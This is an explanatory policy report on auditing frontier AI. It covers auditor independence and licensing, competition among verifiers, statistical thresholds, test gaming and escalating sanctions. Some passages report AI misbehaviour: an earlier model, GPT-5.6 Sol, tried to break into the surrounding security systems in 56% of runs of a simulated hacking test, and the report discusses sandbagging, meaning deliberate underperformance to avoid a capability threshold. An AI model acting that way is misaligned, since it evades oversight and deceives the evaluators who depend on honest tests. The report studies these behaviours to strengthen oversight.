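An auditor also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. If an engineer who ran a developer's biological weapons tests leaves on 1 March 2029 and joins an audit firm, she can't help audit those tests until March 2030, but she could probably join an audit of the company's data centre security in April 2029. This seems sensible while auditors have to recruit from the companies they examine. But people in the industry often have to hold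 their shares for much longer than a year, so the general rule on financial interests will have to cover many of the remaining conflicts. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period before auditors can take jobs at developers they have audited, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. Mondaq's summary mentions no such rule.

The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate violations. A confirmed violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements, which gives accounting firms an advantage.

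Registration shows that an auditor has accepted certain rules, while IVO status is supposed to show that it is competent. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must set out its qualifications and the tests, measurements and methods it proposes to use. The agency will consider the applicant's expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it can reach conclusions free of the audited company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending IVO status that take into account misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other things.

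The law gave the agency until the start of 2028. Newsom brought the date forward in an executive order on 18 September, so the agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The working groups helping with the standards and criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so future auditees will have some say in who may audit them.

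A voluntary audit mainly helps a company if it is sued over harm from an AI system. SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose the invoice-paying agent from the earlier examples sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, and the supplier sues. The company can cite its audit as evidence that it took care, but the judge can't dismiss the case on that ground alone.

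Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear. GovBuddy's text mentions the performance of an audit but not its result, so a company that failed its audit might try to take credit for having had one. The supplier's lawyers would then presumably ask what the auditor found and whether the company fixed it. A cautious company might decide it is safer not to have the findings in writing, which would defeat the purpose of the law.

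### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require anyone who does adequacy assessments to hold an IVO licence. The Commerce Department would have to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on granting and revoking licences.

The department would have to revoke a licence if an IVO's plan turned out to be materially misleading, if the IVO lost its independence, or if technology made its methods obsolete, among other grounds. The most unusual ground is about results. An IVO loses its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. The US House of Representatives bill allows one exception, for which the IVO must demonstrate two things:

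1. It identified the weakness in a report and recommended corrective actions that would have been adequate.
2. The failure happened because the developer didn't carry out those actions, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

Suppose an IVO reports in March that 300 employees can copy a model's weights, and recommends cutting the number to 20 and adding hardware controls. The developer does nothing, and in August an employee sells the weights to a criminal group. The IVO keeps its licence if it can show that its advice would have prevented the theft. It would lose the licence if it had noticed the problem but recommended only a training course, or if the thief had used a second weakness that the IVO had missed.

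The exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing and to recommend fixes that would work. Without it, an IVO could lose its licence because a client ignored good advice, and IVOs might avoid the riskiest developers, which need assessment most.

It also gives an IVO a reason to recommend too much. Say a licence is worth $20 million to an IVO, and leaving a minor weakness out of its report carries a 1 in 200 chance of losing that licence. The omission costs the IVO $100,000 on average, while including the weakness takes only a paragraph. The IVO will therefore recommend the repair even if it costs the developer $3 million and does almost nothing for safety. A report with 80 such recommendations protects the IVO but makes it hard for anyone to find the three that matter. The regulations could help by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations by severity.

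Letting developers choose their IVO creates the opposite pressure, because an IVO known for making 80 recommendations will lose clients to one known for making ten. The two pressures may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the right level of caution.

The licence matters so much because victims could hardly ever sue the IVO. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied. Some immunity is defensible, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor and few organisations would accept that risk. But the bill requires only that the IVO held a licence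 at the time, whereas Brundage and colleagues, who also favour legal protection for auditors, would make it conditional on following established best practices.

### Should verifiers compete?

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to secure them, and AI companies choose among those bodies. The IVO model from Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, is similar. This approach is attractive because governments are slow and short of technical staff, while competing private bodies can keep improving their tests.

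The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks the idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs) has a fatal flaw. Before 2008, a bank that wanted a top rating for a bundle of loans could go to another credit rating agency if the first refused. The government certified these agencies, as it would certify IVOs. Penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once. Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum the government demands and to compete on speed and price.

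In some markets customers correct this, because someone who buys a building doesn't want it to burn down. Scholl doubts that AI customers will do the same, since much of the harm would fall on other people. Some customers may even prefer a lightly checked product with more features.

Fathom relies on the government's power to revoke a bad IVO's licence. This is a weak safeguard if the government waits for a disaster before using it. Suppose a lenient IVO's clients have, between them, a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The IVO then has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without one, and will win plenty of business in the meantime.

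The federal bill gives Fathom's side better answers to some objections. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to re-check an IVO's findings without waiting for a disaster. It would also receive each report when the developer does, so a developer couldn't hide a bad report and quietly try another IVO, as banks could with ratings. Scholl objects that a verifier under Fathom's scheme can penalize a client only by giving up its own income. Under the bill, an IVO could also refer violations to the attorney general, and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These provisions improve on the rating agency system, but a developer could still ask around before hiring an IVO, and the re-checks only help if the department has the money and staff to order them regularly.

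Scholl also considers random assignment, which people proposed for the rating agencies, and argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This seems too strong, because the body that assigns the work could give more of it to IVOs whose findings hold up when someone rechecks them. IVOs would then compete to be accurate, much as Gujarat's auditors did when their pay depended on the back-checks. Such rechecking would be harder to arrange in AI, where many findings are judgements that nobody can measure again.

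### Who audits the auditors

Licensing does little if the licensing body never looks at the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. As a private body, it might change its methods faster than a ministry.

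Such a body could pick one audit in five, read the auditor's working papers, and repeat some of the tests. In the earlier example, re-tests that raised the chance of catching a false pass from 5% to 20% were enough to make honesty the better choice. But re-testing would also give one more organisation access to developers' secrets. The Commerce Department could instead ask a second IVO to repeat the first one's work, but the second IVO would be checking a competitor. It might be too harsh, or it might go easy on the first in the hope of lenient treatment in return.

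The accounting board's inspections detect poor auditing but haven't cured it. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors careless about detail and too fond of ticking boxes. Penalties can also be small. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid fines of just $745,000.

Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. AI auditing could have this problem from the start. If three IVOs held licences and one of them assessed half of the largest developers, revoking its licence would leave those developers with no assessor, so an official might be reluctant to find anything wrong. Smaller sanctions would be easier to use. SB 813 provides for suspension, and the federal bill lets regulations require corrective action from IVOs. The federal bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which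 investigates for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

### Are there enough auditors?

No organisation seems to hold IVO status yet, since California has not published its criteria and Congress has not passed the federal bill. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised evaluators and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards.

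Whether this is enough depends on how thorough the audits are. If six developers each needed a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the work would take 36 people. If each needed 40, still a small team compared with those that examine the largest banks, it would take 240, which is most of the field. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably cover all the frontier developers at the lower assurance levels but not at the highest. They also warn that a sudden rise in demand may reward firms that produce poor audits quickly.

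Illinois will create such a rise in 2028. The Malackowskis point out that its law requires a competent auditor with access to frontier safety expertise, but sets up no licence, register or disciplinary board. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a set of rules but have little experience with frontier models. Evaluation organisations have that experience, but they mostly run tests and don't certify compliance. The Malackowskis add that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, which in their view the law forbids. They may be reading the law too broadly, because it bars a shared financial interest, and an unpaid research partnership isn't obviously one. The Malackowskis also helped found a company that sells AI assurance, so they could gain from a new profession.

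One practical solution is for an accounting firm to sign the audit and hire an evaluation organisation to test the models. The federal bill expressly allows IVOs to subcontract, as long as the signing IVO remains responsible for everything.

The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four recent bills that lost an audit requirement in the legislature, including SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law. Business groups opposed to AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, resources, and rules for auditors' conduct. They had a point, but organisations are unlikely to train many auditors before anyone has to hire them. Illinois chose to require audits first, with about 18 months' notice, while California began by building the profession and left the requirement for later.

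### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the state's emergency services office and outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four experts: Hadfield, the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

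The report's proposals would make independent verification compulsory. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's safety standards into tests, assess the large developers continuously, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would close the gap in the Illinois Act, under which officials may see only what the developer does not redact. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked expertise.

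CalMatters reports that the group also wants California to consider having state officials assign evaluations, instead of letting AI companies hire their own auditors. This differs from the original scheme of panel member Hadfield, in which companies choose their own regulators. The group wants the state only to consider assigning evaluations, and licensing alone would leave the choice with the developer.

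Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes another recommendation, under which companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could make that proof a condition of developing models any further. This would help auditors considerably, because at present a developer loses little if an auditor writes that it couldn't confirm something, and so can benefit from withholding evidence. Under the proposal, the same finding could lead a court to stop the developer's work.

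The group's funding proposal is less convincing. It would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. With a 10% surcharge, for example, a developer that chose a more thorough $3 million audit over a $1 million one would pay an extra $200,000 in surcharges. A levy on AI development spending would raise money without making good audits more expensive, and it could also pay the auditors.

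None of this is law. Legislators return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin says Becerra also mentioned independent verification when he welcomed the report, but that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. A law that legislators approve in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the Illinois audit duty begins, unless they pass it as an urgent measure or in a special session.

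## How findings are compared with an operating threshold

Even an independent auditor's finding of 3 unauthorised actions in 3,000 tasks has no effect until somebody decides whether that rate is acceptable. AI developers and regulators use two kinds of threshold to decide. A system breaches a safety threshold, such as the payments agent's limit of 1 per 1,000, when its measured protection falls too low. A model crosses a capability threshold when it becomes dangerous enough to need more protection, even if nothing has gone wrong.

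### How the two kinds of threshold combine

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity capability. A model has this capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also has it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

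A model that crosses a capability threshold can normally still be deployed. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model with lighter safeguards if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, but required stronger safeguards before the company could deploy a model that had passed the threshold.

OpenAI went through this sequence with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In one expert-led test, the model had bypassed a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer running the browser. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company delayed parts of the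 development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI used the capability threshold to determine that it needed stronger safeguards. To decide whether it had them, it also needed a safety threshold, but it was much vaguer about that one. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI gave no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

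### What 3,000 tests can show

Even with a clear pass mark, a test only estimates a system's true failure rate. If the payments agent takes no unauthorised actions in 3,000 tasks, its true rate probably isn't zero and could still be about 1 in 1,000, which is 3 divided by the number of tasks. This figure is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no unauthorised actions would occur less than 5% of the time.

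If the auditor instead finds three unauthorised actions, the best estimate is 1 per 1,000, which equals the limit. The upper bound is about 2.6 per 1,000. An agent with that rate would average nearly eight unauthorised actions in 3,000 tasks, but would take three or fewer about one time in twenty. The lower bound, calculated the same way, is about 0.3 per 1,000.

Whether the agent is restricted depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must prove safety, the agent runs freely only when the upper bound is within the limit, whereas a regulator that must prove danger can restrict the agent only when the lower bound is above the limit.

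| Unauthorised actions in 3,000 tasks | Best estimate per 1,000 | 95% lower and upper bounds | If the developer must prove safety | If the regulator must prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 1.0 | Runs | Runs |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.02 and 1.6 | Restricted | Runs |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 and 2.6 | Restricted | Runs |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.9 and 3.9 | Restricted | Runs |
| 7 | 2.3 | 1.1 and 4.4 | Restricted | Restricted |

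A result of one to six unauthorised actions proves neither safety nor danger, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI placed the burden on itself in August, when it acted because it could not rule out a Critical capability. Under the July version of the US House of Representatives bill, if a developer contests an emergency order at a hearing, the Secretary of Commerce has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

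Developers face the same uncertainty with capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards in these cases, though it admits that its uncertainty makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

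### False alarms and misses

Any rule will sometimes restrict a good agent (a false alarm) or leave a bad one running (a miss). In the earlier example, a good agent averages 0.5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks and a bad one averages 2. Suppose an auditor tests each on 3,000 tasks.

| Rule | Agent runs freely after | Good agents restricted | Bad agents left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove safety | 0 unauthorised actions | 78% | Under 1% |
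| Best estimate must be within the limit | 3 or fewer | 7% | 15% |
| Regulator must prove danger | 6 or fewer | Under 1% | 61% |

The strict rule, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, would restrict most of the good agents, and the lenient rule, which puts it on the regulator, would miss most of the bad ones. With a longer test of 30,000 tasks, the strict rule would restrict only about 8% of good agents, and the lenient rule would miss under 1% of bad ones. Paying for a longer test may therefore be the cheapest way to settle an argument about the burden of proof.

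When that isn't possible, the regulator can weigh the cost of each mistake. Suppose restricting a good agent costs $50,000 in staff time, and failing to restrict a bad one costs $600,000 in stolen money. Restricting an agent is then cheaper on average whenever the chance that it is bad exceeds 50/650, or about 8%. If half of all agents are bad, an agent that takes one unauthorised action in 3,000 tasks has a 4% chance of being bad, and an agent that takes two has a 15% chance. The regulator should therefore let the agent run after one unauthorised action and restrict it after two. This rule is stricter than going by the best estimate, but it doesn't require a perfect score.

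False alarms and missed attacks harm different people, which makes it hard to agree on how much each matters. OpenAI warns that the monitors it added for Astra will sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Those users notice every false alarm, while most of the people whom a missed attack would harm don't know the threshold exists.

### Margins, and when to lift a restriction

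A developer that wants to pass reliably needs an agent whose true rate of unauthorised actions is well below the limit. If the limit is 1 per 1,000 tasks and the developer must prove safety in a test of 10,000 tasks, the agent can take at most four unauthorised actions. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a true rate of about 0.2 per 1,000, a fifth of the limit. A regulator can also build in a margin, for example by issuing a warning at 0.5 per 1,000 so that the developer can fix the agent before the rate reaches 1. Margins allow for measurement error and for an agent that gets worse between audits.

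For capability thresholds, the margin has to cover the progress a model may make before the next test. Anthropic once used a fixed sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much a model would improve with further research. These estimates reflect the uncertainty better but give an auditor less to check.

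The level for lifting a restriction should be stricter than the level that triggers it. Suppose a regulator restricts the payments agent after more than three unauthorised actions in 3,000 tasks, and lifts the restriction after any test with three or fewer. A bad agent that takes 2 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks passes such a test 15% of the time. If the developer repairs nothing and takes the test four times, it has a 48% chance of getting the restriction lifted. If the regulator lifts the restriction only after a test with at most one unauthorised action, the chance falls to 7%.

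This gap also stops an agent from going in and out of restriction at random. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 per 1,000 passes about 65% of tests with the lenient mark. With monthly tests and no gap, its status would change five or six times a year even though the agent stayed the same. Bank regulators also set buffers above their minimum capital requirements, so a bank faces restrictions before its capital falls to the minimum.

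With a stricter release level, many properly repaired agents would need a second test. Such an agent, at 0.5 unauthorised actions per 1,000, would take one or none in only 56% of tests of this length. A longer test for release would make this less common.

The House bill uses the same threshold for imposing and lifting emergency orders. The Secretary may restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and must lift the order once lifting it would no longer create such a risk. Each order must state criteria for its removal, but stricter criteria would have little effect because the developer could still rely on the general rule. This rule protects developers from restrictions that are no longer justified, but it could also release a model whose risk is only just below the level that led to the order.

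### When the test doesn't resemble real use

These calculations assume that the test tasks are a random sample of the agent's real work. Suppose 95% of the company's invoices are ordinary, and the agent takes 0.3 unauthorised actions per 1,000 of them. The other 5% are unusual, perhaps from new suppliers or in foreign currencies, and the rate for these is 20 per 1,000. The agent's real overall rate is about 1.3 per 1,000, which breaches the limit. If only 1% of the test invoices are unusual, the auditor will measure a rate of about 0.5 and the agent will pass. Running more tests with the same mix will only make the auditor more certain of the wrong number. The auditor should test the two groups separately and weight the results by how often each kind of invoice arrives.

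Errors also tend to come in groups. If 3,000 test invoices use only 30 layouts and the agent misreads one of them, it may fail a hundred times for a single reason. If the test leaves out that layout, it will miss the error. Either way, the auditor has closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, and the true upper bound is much higher than the formula gives.

Random sampling is least useful for judging how a system holds up against people who are trying to break it, because their requests aren't typical. They look for requests that work, then reuse and share them. If a model refuses 91.5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 59% chance of getting through. This isn't an estimate of Astra's actual risk, because real attempts are unlikely to be independent and OpenAI has other defences, such as software that looks for misuse across an account. But it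 shows that a refusal rate means little unless auditors also know how often an attacker can try again. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test safeguards under strong attack as well as in ordinary use.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave when given the chance. In a simulated hacking test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The comparison is encouraging, but the announcement doesn't include the number of runs. If there were 100 runs with no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, while 10,000 runs with no attempts would lower that upper bound to 0.03%.

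### Combined scores

Averaging an auditor's measurements can hide a serious failure. Suppose the payments agent scores 99 for correct amounts, 98 for avoiding duplicate payments, 97 for record-keeping, 99 for speed and 45 for resisting fraudulent instructions. Its average is 87.6, so it passes if the pass mark is 85, even though it follows fraudulent instructions more than half the time. Changing the weights helps only if somebody knows in advance which component will fail.

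The usual remedy is to set a minimum for each component, so that an agent can't make up for obeying fraudsters by being fast. China's standard for generative AI services already does roughly this, with separate pass marks for acceptable answers and for refusals. But every added component with a minimum is another chance of a false alarm. If a good agent has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent components by bad luck, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time. Auditors should therefore keep minimums for the failures that matter and only report the rest.

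Averages are even harder to defend when the components have no common unit. According to *SAIOP*, a proposal that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes, a capability threshold alone won't stop an AI from going rogue, and a system also needs a safe operating limit set by capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics. The claim about capability thresholds seems right. But nobody knows how many points of ethics should make up for a loss of governance, so a limit on all five would need a separate judgement on each.

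### Gaming a known test

A developer that knows the test can pass it without making the system safer. Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 test invoices and the agent mishandles 12. If the developer blocks the suppliers on those 12 invoices, the agent will score perfectly, but an auditor who tested it on 1,000 new invoices would still find about 12 errors. The developer may not intend to cheat, since engineers naturally repair the failures they can see. A model can also learn test answers by accident if they appear in its training data.

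OpenAI ran into this problem, which researchers call contamination, when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. The company built a private version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Auditors should worry more about contamination on safety tests, where it hides danger, than on capability tests, where it makes a model look more dangerous than it is and may lead the developer to add safeguards the model doesn't need.

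A model that does badly on a capability test may not be subject to the safeguards that a better score would require. Brundage and colleagues call deliberately underperforming to avoid a threshold "sandbagging", and they want auditors to try hard enough to bring out what the model can really do.

Held-back tests, which the developer never sees, are the best defence against training to the test, but they become less reliable with repeated use. A developer that gets a score after each of 20 attempts will learn roughly what scores well, so the auditor should limit attempts and retire old questions. New questions make it harder to compare this year's score with last year's, though repeating a small secret set each year would help.

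It also helps if auditors choose the metrics, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. But if each auditor also set the acceptable level of risk, a developer could look for a lenient one. It makes sense for the regulator to set the limit (1 per 1,000) and the auditor to decide how to measure the risk, with the developer learning the details only afterwards.

### Numerical limits and standards of judgement

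Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare specific rules with broad principles for regulating frontier AI. Rules are clearer to developers and easier for regulators to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle such as "systems should be safe" adapts better but costs more to enforce. They recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Their advice assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, so doubting this is a reason to prefer more rules.

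The House bill's standard for adequacy assessments is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two IVOs could apply this principle as a calculation and reach opposite results. Both might expect a model to bring benefits worth $50 billion and think a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. If one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes, but if the other puts it at 1 in 20, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. No existing test could show which probability is right.

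If the second IVO expected benefits of $150 billion, however, it would have to accept the same 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe. Many people would object, particularly those who share the danger but not the profits. A fixed ceiling on risk would avoid this, though it might block a model whose benefits really were enormous.

Anthropic relies on judgement too. For each capability threshold, its current policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide. It also says it can't promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, the research centre GovAI welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the new documents still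 depend largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### How far numbers are possible now

Anthropic's policy includes numbers in its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, the threshold is an 81-fold gain. An auditor could check the arithmetic but would still have to judge what caused the speed-up. Anthropic revised this threshold again in July 2026 and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

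OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises measurable capability thresholds, but says only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a set of ratings from December 2025, gives OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, with some credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI doesn't explicitly connect that definition to its capability thresholds. The framework now has some legal importance, since OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach when explaining how it meets California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice.

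Vague wording also makes companies hard to compare. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that two companies could test equally capable models and disagree about whether they have to pause. He would replace phrases such as "significant uplift" with concrete demonstrations, such as a research team that advances more than twice as fast with the model as without it. He would also count any unlisted task of equal difficulty, which prevents developers from exploiting gaps in the list but again requires judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticises "meaningful uplift", which identifies a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

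*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that established risk standards begin with how much risk is tolerable, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each new model may add 10% to the risk from the best existing one, ten releases can multiply the total by 2.6, even though each release looked acceptable. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

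Numerical thresholds work well for events that are frequent and easy to recognise, such as unauthorised payments, but badly for catastrophes. To show by counting alone that a model causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million uses, an auditor would need to observe about three million uses without one. Researchers therefore try to build an estimate from smaller parts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones leading to it.

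In a much simplified example, 200 criminal groups a year try to use a model for a serious attack. Safeguards stop 98% of them, and each of the remaining four has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding only because of the model. That gives an expected 0.2 extra attacks a year. If the safeguards stop only 96%, the figure doubles to 0.4, so an auditor would know to measure the safeguards especially carefully. The number of groups would still be largely a guess.

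Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to decide whether 0.2 attacks a year is too many, and according to the paper, there is no widely agreed line between acceptable and intolerable risk. The House bill defines how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but it doesn't set a probability at which the risk of one becomes unacceptable.

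## Why sanctions rise in steps

A regulator with a clear threshold and an honest audit still has to decide how to respond when a system fails. The simplest policy would be to impose the same very large penalty for every violation. Analysis of that policy usually starts with a condition from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

### Becker's condition

Suppose the company that runs the payments agent could save $20 million by dropping the employee checks its regulator requires. Call this gain *G*, the chance that someone detects the violation *p*, and the penalty *F*. A company that cares only about money complies if

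*pF* > *G*.

If a company stands to gain $20 million from a violation and has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $80 million to deter it. A penalty equal to the gain would be far too small, because the violation would go unpenalized three times out of four.

A higher chance of detection can make up for a smaller penalty, and vice versa. If the chance of detection is 50%, any penalty above $40 million is enough, but at 10% the penalty has to exceed $200 million. The chance of detection depends on how often audits happen and how good they are. An auditor who notices the missing checks half the time has to visit in half of all years for the yearly chance of detection to reach 25%.

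Regulators can't rely on enormous fines and very few audits, even though that would seem to satisfy the condition at the lowest cost. A company with only $60 million can't pay an $80 million fine, so detecting its violations less than a third of the time won't deter it. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) note in *Escalation of Scrutiny* that bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure all limit what the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can charge. The agency would also lose public support if it drove plants out of business over small infractions. Auditors make mistakes too, and these do more damage when the penalty is huge.

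### When the regulator chooses whether to audit

Becker's condition treats the chance of detection as fixed. In the inspection game, a standard economic model, the regulator chooses whether to audit and the company chooses whether to violate, each without knowing the other's choice. Say an audit costs $1 million and always detects a violation, catching a violation is worth $10 million to the regulator, and the penalty is $80 million.

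If the company always complied with the rules, the regulator would stop paying for audits, and the company would then start violating them. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The regulator audits 25% of the time, which makes the expected penalty equal to the company's $20 million gain from violating the rules. The company violates them 10% of the time, which makes the expected value of an audit equal to its cost.

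If lawmakers double the penalty to $160 million, the regulator can save money by auditing only 12.5% of the time, but the company still violates 10% of the time. Lowering the cost of each audit to $500,000 cuts the violation rate to 5%. It also helps to commit the regulator in advance. If the law requires it to audit in 30% of years, whatever it expects to find, violating never pays. This is a good argument for audits on a fixed schedule, such as the yearly ones in Illinois.

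### Worse violations, bigger penalties

Under a flat penalty, a company that has already broken one rule has no reason to avoid further violations. The economist George Stigler called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. Suppose a company can save $2 million by skipping a required safety test, or $20 million in total by also removing the employee checks. In either case, the fine is $100 million and the chance of detection is 25%. A company that has skipped the test, perhaps by mistake, can save another $18 million by removing the checks, at no extra risk.

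To prevent this, the difference between the two fines, multiplied by the chance of detection, must exceed the extra gain:

*p*(*F*₂ − *F*₁) > *G*₂ − *G*₁.

Here the difference between the two fines has to be more than $72 million. If the regulator can fine the large violation at most $100 million, the fine for the small one must be below $28 million. It must also be above $8 million, or skipping the test would be profitable.

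The argument assumes that companies choose between violations of different seriousness and that the top penalty has a limit. Under these assumptions, raising the penalty for small violations can lead to more large ones. Punishing a second offence more than the first needs a different justification.

### Starting with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then moves up through civil and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

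Raising sanctions in steps makes sense if companies have mixed motives and the regulator can't tell at first whether a violation was an honest mistake or calculated. A mild first response helps the regulator find out, because a company that wanted to comply will fix the problem. Starting with a heavy fine might make that company defensive and less willing to share information. Most cases should end with mild sanctions, provided companies believe the regulator will impose harsher ones if it has to.

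Ostrom's research on shared resources also supports a mild first response. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules for common land might demand a bottle of sake, while a persistent offender risked ostracism or banishment. Ostrom thought a small penalty often worked because it reminded offenders that people were watching and reassured everyone else that they weren't fools to obey. A heavy fine could turn someone who broke a rule in a bad year against the whole system.

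This explanation assumes that members watch one another, deal with one another for years, and will mostly comply if others do. It predicts that mild penalties will be enough for most members. The evidence comes from comparing communities rather than from experiments, so mild penalties may partly result from trust that already existed. The explanation also fits AI less well, because villagers who overuse a pasture damage something they all depend on, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the industry.

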